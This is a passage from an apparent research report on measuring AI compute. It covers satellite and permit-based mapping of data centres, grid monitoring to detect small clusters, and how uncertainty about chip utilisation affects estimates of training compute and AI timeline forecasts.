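Sales records also don't show what the chips are used for or how busy they are, and an owner's rental revenue is little help. To check its figures for CoreWeave, Epoch AI assumed that customers rented 80% of the company's GPU-hours, at $2 an hour for Hoppers and $3 for Blackwells. Those assumptions give a predicted revenue of $4.93 billion for 2025, close to the actual $5.1 billion. But the prediction would be the same if customers had rented only 60% of the hours and paid a third more for each.

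## Locating data centres by imagery, permits and electricity use

Sales records show that a chip exists and often who bought it, but rarely where it is, so researchers look for the data centres themselves. A large AI data centre needs so much cooling and power equipment that much of it stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Its builder usually also has to apply for permits that anyone can read. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits in a public map of large sites, which on 3 December 2026 covered an estimated 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity.

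### Finding a site

Epoch AI's researchers begin most searches by reading company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media. For example, they first learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. They knew only the county, so they searched satellite images for large areas of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they resembled Amazon's campus in Indiana. Sometimes they find sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

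From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory, but it has a distinctive combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators along the walls, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. A large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

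Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres wide, small enough to show when builders clear land and put on roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and often the owner, the address and the number of buildings planned. Many owners install enough backup for the whole site, so adding up the generators' capacity gives a first estimate of the site's power demand. This estimate is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have backup for only part of their load. Permits also describe plans, which may change, and many governments publish few permits.

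Images can help check companies' claims about construction. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that builders had not finished the foundations 18 days before the announcement, and that the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026.

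The same report describes aerial photographs that showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1 in April 2025, although xAI had permission for only 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

### From fans to megawatts

Chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, so the amount of cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can use. Epoch AI's model estimates the capacity of a cooling unit from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The researchers derived these relationships from the specifications of hundreds of products. They then calculate:

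IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from equipment other than servers and networks, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole site's power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other owners unless it has better evidence.

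One building at a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. For these towers, the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which is about 212 megawatts by standard conversions.

Few sites allow such an exact check. Product specifications suggest that a site's true capacity could be between half and twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. For Colossus 1, the model gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300 megawatts.

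In practice the errors seem smaller. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, its model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. But the researchers had adjusted the model using the same comparisons, so it may be less accurate on new sites. They think 80% of their IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site listed at 200 megawatts would then have an 80% chance of having a true IT power between about 143 and 280 megawatts.

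Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The equipment was actually air-cooled condensers, which have large fans but remove less heat than cooling towers. The model also does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, whose cooling is hard to analyse from above.

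Researchers can reduce errors by combining sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

### From megawatts to H100e

No satellite can see which chips are inside a building. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who study AI compute, argued in late 2024 that this limits what images can reveal about computing power. Epoch AI's answer is to take the power from images and the type of chip from other evidence. If the owner has not said what it installed, Epoch AI assumes the chips that the owner was buying one quarter before the site opened. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, that means a mix of two generations of TPU. The number of chips is then:

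number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of each server, such as processors and memory. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers equipment outside the AI servers, such as network switches. Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's H100e value gives the site's computing capacity.

A wrong guess about the chips can matter more than a typical error in the power estimate. The same power supports 1.75 times as many H100 equivalents if the chips are Blackwells in GB200 systems instead of H100s. If the power estimate is also off by a factor of 1.4 in the same direction, the final figure is off by a factor of about 2.5.

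There is also some risk of circular reasoning, because Epoch AI's ownership figures for xAI come from its estimates of xAI's data centres, and its figures for Amazon come partly from its estimates of Amazon's sites. Epoch AI therefore uses only the independent parts of the ownership data to guess which chips a site contains. But for xAI, agreement between the ownership data and the map is not evidence that either is right.

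### Colossus 2, image by image

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* documents how SpaceX's largest data centre grew. The site is in Memphis, Tennessee, and its gas turbines are just across the state border in Mississippi.

| Date | What images showed | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Land clearing beside an existing building | – | 0 |
| 8 September 2025 | 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts, and turbines not yet fully connected | – | 0 |
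| 19 October 2025 | Turbines apparently connected | 239 megawatts | 278,000 |
| 6 April 2026 | First array of air-cooled condensers running, more chillers | 490 megawatts | 556,000 |
| 15 June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power, turbines for about 900 | 946 megawatts | 1,112,000 |

The last two columns rely heavily on SpaceX's filing for its share offering. The filing described a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean server power. Its estimate for October follows directly:

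IT power = 210 megawatts × 1.14 ≈ 239 megawatts

computing capacity = 110,000 × 2.53 ≈ 278,000 H100e

The images mainly show when each cluster could have started running and whether the site had enough cooling and electricity for it. In June, the filing's figures implied 946 megawatts of IT power, while the visible cooling suggested 850 megawatts and the visible turbines 900. The three figures agree well, given how uncertain each one is. They are good evidence that SpaceX could run the chips it had planned, but the images cannot confirm that it had installed all of them.

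Images of Colossus 2 contradicted Elon Musk's announcement that the site had reached one gigawatt. Epoch AI's researchers could see only about 350 megawatts of cooling at the time, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI now estimates that the site has 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1.475 million H100 equivalents, which makes it the largest known AI data centre.

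In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would pass one gigawatt of total power in February 2026. This was somewhat early, as the site had only 490 megawatts of IT power in April and passed one gigawatt of total power by June. The forecast that it would reach 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026 was accurate.

Epoch AI lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceX's own AI laboratory as the users of Colossus 2, but does not give each user's share of the capacity, which images cannot show.

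### Signs that a site is running

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a site in Inner Mongolia that has no comparable filing. The researchers look for signs of activity in satellite images. A spinning fan leaves coloured smears because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Cooling towers may also give off visible water vapour.

In March 2026, vapour was visible above some of Building 1's towers but not above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. By May, some of Building 4's fans were turning and cars stood outside, so Epoch AI counted the building as operational. By August, a third building was running, and the site had an estimated 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100 equivalents.

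Turning fans show that a building is producing heat, but they don't reliably show how many of its chips are working. Epoch AI assumes that 76% of the racks are occupied, based on a reported rate for the surrounding district. If Huawei had filled every rack, the site would have about 107,000 H100e, a third more than under Epoch AI's assumption.

Horinger had 18% as much IT power as Colossus 2 had in June, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that it had 7% as much computing capacity. Huawei's Ascend chips do less computing per watt, so comparing sites by power alone would make Chinese capacity look much larger than it is.

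For some sites, the owner of the chips is uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes the chips at a campus in Inner Mongolia, equivalent to about 123,000 H100s, as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance".

### How much of the world's capacity is on the map

Outsiders can now locate a much larger share of AI compute than they could in 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) presented a database of computing clusters, compiled mainly from company statements and press reports, that covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. In November 2025, Epoch AI launched its satellite-based map with 13 American sites. These sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered by then, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which rounds the share to about 15%.

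Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* put the mapped sites' share of world capacity at 26% at the end of March 2026. In mid-September the share was 44%, across 86 sites. The map now has 99 sites. The latest estimate is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, because both the capacity of the mapped sites and the world total are uncertain.

The map has had to grow quickly to maintain its coverage because chip sales are growing fast. The mapped sites have a total of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The five largest average about 1,100 H100e per megawatt, and at that rate all the mapped sites would have about 17 million H100e. If the average were 900 because other sites have older chips, the total would be about 14 million. Both estimates are at least five times the mapped capacity in November 2025. If 14 to 17 million H100e is 46% of the world total, roughly 30 to 37 million are in operation. This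 is plausible if companies had bought about 42 million by the end of September and had not yet installed all of them.

Epoch AI had initially mapped about 15% of AI compute, leaving about 85% unmapped. TechSpot reversed these shares, writing that a "hidden subset" of obscure facilities accounted for about 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten interpret the 15% correctly but apply it to the later total of 20.2 million H100e. That would put about 3 million H100e on the map, but the original count was 2.5 million.

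Unlocated capacity is not necessarily concealed. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, prioritises large sites, and has only recently expanded beyond the United States. It also says that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and could together hold significant capacity. A TPU in a Google building that opened in 2020 would usually count as unlocated, even if Google lists the building in its public directory.

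### Power draw as a guide to use

The 99 sites have a total power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads, which is nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI estimates that such data centres use 60–80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. For the mapped sites, this would be about 12 to 16 gigawatts.

Servers draw less than their rated power even when they are busy, so this range is not a utilisation rate. In measurements collected by Parshall (2026) in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a server with eight H100s and a rating of 10.2 kilowatts averaged at most 76% of that rating, even on the heaviest jobs. A cluster of such servers could therefore work without a break and still draw less than 80% of its rated power.

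Idle chips, on the other hand, still use electricity. In the stalled training job at Samsung SDS, each GPU drew about 190 watts while stuck, compared with around 1,000 watts when working. If a site consisted only of such GPUs, an average draw of 70% would mean that they worked 63% of the time:

0.63 × 1,000 + 0.37 × 190 ≈ 700 watts

A reading of 70% could therefore come from chips that run nearly all the time below their rated power, or from chips that run at full power but are idle for more than a third of the day.

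Power use is an even weaker guide to useful work. A chip repeating calculations lost in a crash draws about as much power as one doing new work. Newer chips also do more arithmetic per watt, so a site's output can rise after an upgrade while its electricity use stays the same. Meter readings are most informative when they are low, because if a large site draws only a fifth of its capacity, most of its chips can't be heavily used.

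Outsiders rarely have even this evidence, because meter readings belong to the owner and the electricity company. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images much better for tracking construction than activity, since little changes outside a finished building. Researchers with detailed meter readings can try to tell training from inference by how the power draw varies over time, which is one of the verification methods discussed later.

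### The smallest sites that satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite imagery can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling plant is unusually large for the building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A one-megawatt site has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and the cooling at a 0.1-megawatt site has no distinctive features.

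The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin, since it comes from a single image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit may be lower. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also say that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

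Recognising a data centre in a photograph is easier than finding one in a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding sites from scratch. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, including those that do no AI work. Epoch AI has mapped 99 AI sites, most of them far above 10 megawatts. For now, search time seems to limit the map more than image quality does.

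### Finding small sites through the electricity grid

Electricity meters can reveal sites that are too small for satellites. Parshall examined whether monitoring the American grid could find clusters of just 16 H100s, the largest that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered. Each GPU and its share of the server draws about one kilowatt in practice, and cooling adds about 60%:

16 × 1 kilowatt × 1.6 ≈ 26 kilowatts

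A small AI cluster uses about as much electricity as 20 American households, and its load is unusually steady. Engineers measure steadiness by the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5 because it closes at night, while an AI cluster that runs around the clock has one close to 1. Parshall concludes that a small cluster with its own meter would nearly always stand out.

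In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. If the same share held for all of the roughly 492,000 American buildings that use that much power, inspectors would have about 3,700 ordinary buildings to check. A computer model of the country's buildings suggests there would be fewer than ten. Neither figure covers buildings that average between 25 and 50 kilowatts, where the smallest clusters would fall.

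Electricity companies already search for unusual loads. Sacramento's utility flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what a 16-GPU cluster uses. In British Columbia, the utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the meter readings there, and eventually cut electricity theft by over 80%. Parshall estimates that the illegal sites used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The comparison with AI clusters is imperfect because power that a customer pays for leaves no gap between the two readings.

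Parshall also tested how well monitors further up the power network could detect a 26-kilowatt cluster switching on. The test used data from the Caltech campus because no public data were available from the utility equipment that a national system would use. The method may also work on that equipment, but nobody has shown this yet.

If a small cluster is part of a larger customer's load, the meter cannot single it out and someone has to inspect the site. Parshall calculates how many random inspections this would take. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP within two years would require about 131 clusters of 16 GPUs, and about 235,000 American sites are large enough to contain one. Suppose inspectors visit 2.3% of these sites, or about 5,300, over the two years. Each cluster then has a 97.7% chance of escaping inspection, and the chance that all of them escape is

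0.977^131 ≈ 5%

With about 2,650 visits a year, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster. That number is manageable, since the American workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

Smaller training runs are harder to find because they need fewer clusters. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the low estimate for GPT-4o, would need only 13 clusters, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. Under Parshall's least favourable assumptions, they would have to make almost 40,000. These figures assume that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the cluster. If inspectors found it only half the time, they would need roughly twice as many visits.

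The study covers what is technically possible within one country whose meters the inspectors trust. It does not cover sites that generate their own electricity, or privacy law, which may limit who can read the meters.

### A layered tally of world capacity

The table combines these results with the sales, ownership and user estimates. The dates and denominators differ, so the shares are not directly comparable.

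| What outsiders know | Date | H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | End of 2025 | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Probably in operation | End of 2025 | 12–16 million | 60–80% of chips sold |
| Attributed to a named owner | End of 2025 | 15.7 million | 78% of chips sold |
| Matched to a mapped site | End of March 2026 | 5.2 million | 26% of chips sold by the end of 2025 |
| Matched to a mapped site | 3 December 2026 | About 14–17 million | 46% of capacity in operation |
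| Attributed to one of five AI developers | December 2025 | About 6.1 million | 38% of capacity in operation |
| Covered by published utilisation figures | 2024–2026 | Under 0.1 million | Under 0.5% of chips sold by the end of 2025 |

Each row rests on different evidence, so the rows are not successive stages. Many of Google's chips have not been mapped to a site, and the campus in Ulanqab has been mapped but its owner is uncertain. Neither the 22% of chips without a named owner nor the unmapped share measures concealment.

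The 38% attributed to users assumes a one-quarter deployment lag, as in Epoch AI's main scenario. With a two-quarter lag, the same 6.1 million H100e would be about half of the working stock. The rest serves other AI companies, recommender systems, cloud customers and many other users whose shares nobody has estimated in detail.

The last row is a rough total, about 65,000 H100e, for clusters where Meta, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Reflection AI have published both a size and some measure of utilisation. Several of the figures describe one successful training run, and they measure different things. Including the around 500,000 GPUs in the leaked xAI memo would raise the share to about 3%. Google's study covered a much larger fleet but gave an absolute level only for scheduling.

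## What unseen capacity and unknown utilisation do to forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress depend on how much computation goes into new models. Developers of closed models rarely publish this, so forecasters estimate it from chip counts and an assumed utilisation. An error in either changes the estimate proportionally.

### Estimating the compute behind a model

The usual calculation multiplies four numbers:

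training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds of training × MFU

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. At their peak speed, the chips could perform

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP

The table multiplies this by several values for MFU, the share of peak arithmetic that the model's calculation uses.

| MFU | Basis | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
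|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Common assumption | 3.1 × 10^26 | 29 days |
| 21% | Beam, steady training | 1.6 × 10^26 | 56 days |
| 14% | Beam, after interruptions and slow restarts | 1.1 × 10^26 | 84 days |
| 11% | Leaked xAI memo | 8.5 × 10^25 | 106 days |

Some American laws use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips and dates still couldn't tell whether the model was above or below it. The 11% was probably an average over a whole fleet, so a single large run would usually exceed it, but Beam's figures show that a real run can be close to the threshold.

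Outsiders rarely know the other numbers exactly either. Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 chips. Outsiders also have to guess the length of a run if the developer announces only the release date. Epoch AI estimates that training times for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Once runs reach that limit, a forecaster who projects further growth in training compute has to assume more or faster chips.

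### Kaplan's statement about Claude

Anthropic provided a rare check on outside estimates in December 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many of the models used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan and McCandlish were the first authors on the 2020 paper that derived the factor of 6 for training compute, so they presumably counted FLOP in the usual way.

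The statement covers "most" models without naming them. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public information, pointed this out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

Even so, Nesov lowered an earlier estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models. It rested partly on what Anthropic charges for the models' output. The cost of generating a token depends on the size of the model and on how well the provider uses its chips. If utilisation is lower than an analyst assumed, the same price implies a smaller model. Nesov had assumed 60–70% utilisation for inference and now guesses about 40%, along with other changes:

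| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| H100s needed | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The factor of 6 turns these guesses into FLOP:

6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

The number of chips halves, but the FLOP fall by a factor of four because H100s work half as fast in the 16-bit format. Nesov chose the new values to fit Anthropic's statement, and other combinations would fit it too. But the revision shows that a wrong guess about the chips that serve users can distort an estimate of training.

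The size of a developer's fleet is an even weaker guide to a model's training compute. Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic in December 2025 was 1.19 million H100e. That fleet could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half days at an MFU of 40%, or in about nine days at 11%. A forecaster who assumed that Anthropic had spent three months training one model on all its chips at 40% would get 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, which is at least 37 times too high for most of the 2026 models.

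### Room to grow

A developer's total compute still limits how many experiments it can run and how many users it can serve. The five leading developers used an estimated 38% to 50% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, depending on the deployment lag. Epoch AI argues that these developers can therefore grow faster than chip production for a few years by taking a larger share of the total.

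It illustrates this with OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose the two together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total triples. Their share after t years is

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

This doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. It would pass 100% after five and a half years, so the two companies' growth would have to slow before then.

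The result is very sensitive to the growth rates. Epoch AI thinks current spending could increase world capacity two- to threefold each year. If capacity only doubled each year, the two companies would run out of capacity to expand into after 2.3 years. The deployment lag also matters. If all five developers quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would run out after 3.4 years if they started with a 38% share, but after 2.4 years if they started with 50%.

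Once a developer can no longer take a larger share of the world's compute, its own compute can grow only as fast as the world's. To keep that growth at fourfold a year, companies would have to more than double their spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, because even constant spending would keep adding chips for years.

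Later figures fit the assumption of fourfold growth fairly well. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. AI chips have historically given about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so capacity would grow roughly fivefold a year at Anthropic and fourfold at OpenAI. But rental prices rose in 2026, so capacity may be growing more slowly than that.

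As Hutcheson argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, money is probably not the immediate obstacle to expanding AI compute. Construction time may be a bigger one. Epoch AI guesses that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time it takes to build more. If past trends continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but these delays would push it back to about 2035.

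### Whether other capacity can be reassigned

For the first few years, frontier developers hardly need to take over chips now used to recommend videos or serve cloud customers. If world capacity triples in a year, two thirds of the chips at the end of that year are new, so a developer can raise its share by buying or renting a larger part of the new supply. The table extends Epoch AI's illustration and ignores chips that wear out.

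| Year | Share of all compute at year's end | Share of that year's new compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

The last column suggests the room would run out earlier than the 80% figure implies. In the fifth year, Google, Meta, every Chinese company and everyone else would have to share 5% of new chips. Many of them can outbid a start-up. China also has about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022, and American developers are unlikely to get chips that are already there.

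After that, growth would depend on moving existing capacity, and the evidence on how quickly it can move is mixed. At Colossus 1, the user changed within about a month of the announcement. But the chips went from xAI to Anthropic, and both are among the five leading developers, so the group's combined share stayed the same. The site also holds less than 2% of the world's working compute.

Recommender systems are harder to displace because they earn money. Meta has credited AI recommendations with much of a 5% rise in the time people spend on Facebook and a 30% rise for video on Instagram. Outside estimates suggest that Meta split its AI compute about evenly between recommenders and frontier AI in mid-2025, before it gave frontier AI higher priority. An owner can probably shift chips between its divisions within months if its priorities change. Chips spread over many sites would suit inference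 better than one large training run.

Cloud capacity often comes with long contracts, as Epoch AI acknowledges, though a developer can offer to buy out the current user. Google told investors in February 2026 that just over half of its machine-learning compute would go to its cloud business that year, about the same as in 2025.

Some of the compute that seems to be available for frontier models is already running them. When hyperscalers run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, the chips they use don't count towards either developer's total. Epoch AI estimates that these chips may make up as much as another 5% of world compute.

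### How developers divide their compute

Forecasters who know a developer's total compute still have to guess what share goes into final training runs. The best public evidence comes from Denain and Wu's estimates for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, which range from about 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending.

The two Chinese estimates depend on matching spending to the right models. Developers do most of the research for a model months before its release, so Denain and Wu compared each company's reported spending with the models it released one quarter later. For MiniMax, that meant spending from October 2024 to September 2025 and models from the calendar year 2025. They then converted each model's FLOP into dollars, in effect as follows:

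cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Estimates of training cost also depend on utilisation. At $2 per H100-hour, 10^26 FLOP cost about $140 million at a model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of 40% and about $510 million at 11%. If the assumed MFU is too high, estimates understate the cost of final runs and overstate the share of the budget spent on experiments.

Anthropic's IPO filing gives some support to the low shares for final training runs. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers. R&D compute therefore cost at least $4.5 billion. A run of 10^26 FLOP would account for at most 3% of that at an MFU of 40%, or at most 11% at an MFU of 11%. The total for final runs was probably higher, because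 Anthropic trained several models in that time and the largest may have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

Anthropic has also begun to disclose how it uses its R&D compute. Its paper *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute. The company's first figures cover a single week in July 2026, when safety work took about 6% of R&D compute and research led by AI systems took about 12%, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports. One week is too short to show a trend, and the percentages don't show the total amount of compute.

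The share of compute that goes to final training runs can change quickly. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Yet GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5. A forecaster who tracked only final runs would have concluded that OpenAI's effort was shrinking, even though its projected spending on R&D compute nearly doubled. A developer could also double the compute in its final runs without adding chips, by raising their share from 10% to 20%.

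### What better utilisation is worth

Raising MFU from 11% to 40% would give a developer as much computation as having 3.6 times as many chips. If its compute is otherwise growing fourfold a year, that equals about 11 months of growth.

A developer can make that gain only once. A chip with an MFU of 40% could do at most 2.5 times as much arithmetic. In Nvidia's tests, heat and power limits held an H100 to 74% of its advertised peak during long calculations, which would lower that limit to about 1.9 times.

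For a whole fleet, even the first gain is likely to be smaller than 3.6-fold, because inference rarely reaches an MFU near 40%. If half of a fleet serves users at an MFU of 10% and half trains models at 12%, the average is 11%. Raising training to 40% lifts the average to 25%, so the fleet's output grows 2.3-fold.

Not knowing a developer's utilisation affects estimates of how much compute it uses more than estimates of how fast that amount is growing. If the true MFU is always 20% and an analyst always assumes 40%, every estimate is double the true value, but the growth rate is right. The growth rate is wrong if utilisation changes and the analyst assumes it hasn't. Suppose a developer quadruples its chips in a year and also raises its MFU from 20% to 40%. Its computation grows eightfold, but an analyst who assumes a constant 40% calculates only fourfold growth. The analyst will probably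 attribute the resulting extra improvement in the developer's models to better algorithms, and may then expect that progress to continue.

### Compute in timeline models

Timeline models forecast when AI systems will reach particular abilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its AI 2027 scenario on a *Compute Forecast* in which the world's AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it grows 1.5-fold a year. The company's compute therefore grows about 3.4-fold a year, or about 40-fold over three years. If its share stayed constant, its compute would grow only about 11-fold over those three years. The forecast assumes an MFU of 40%.

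The group's newer AI Futures Model uses "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with improvements in software. A developer that learns to get the same result with half the computation has doubled its effective compute. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" would require, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three ways to make this estimate, which start from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue. A constant error in utilisation should matter little in such a model, because it affects past and future compute equally.

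Growth in physical compute still matters a lot to these forecasters. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They expected training compute to grow more slowly, which would delay progress further unless AI sped up research.

In November they moved their forecasts forward because of evidence that AI was speeding up AI development. METR, which assesses AI risks, had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic with access to internal data, including figures for training compute. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain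 the change. But the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4-fold when METR included models from other companies.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's report to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They kept the model's assumptions but discarded every simulated future that did not match this figure. In the remaining futures, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

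The 1.7-fold figure may give AI credit for the effect of extra research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity. Tadepalli uses a simple model of research:

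software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up 1.46-fold. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress speeds up 2-fold. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration in the second case is below 50%.

A rough calculation shows how much this could affect the forecast. When both inputs grow equally, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. On the same scale, 80% of a twofold acceleration is 2^0.80 ≈ 1.7, while 44% is 2^0.44 ≈ 1.4. A 1.4-fold acceleration would be less surprising under the AI Futures Model, and fast dates such as February 2027 would presumably become less likely.

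Tadepalli's argument depends on Anthropic's research compute having grown faster than before, and the public evidence for this is incomplete. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Spending on R&D compute ran at more than twice that rate in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic's total compute spending had already been growing about fourfold a year since 2023. Some of the increase may also reflect higher prices.

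Other forecasters put much less weight on the amount of compute. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's findings as evidence that AI itself is driving the acceleration, and calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who attributes a very large part of the acceleration to gains in compute efficiency rather than to the absolute amount of compute.

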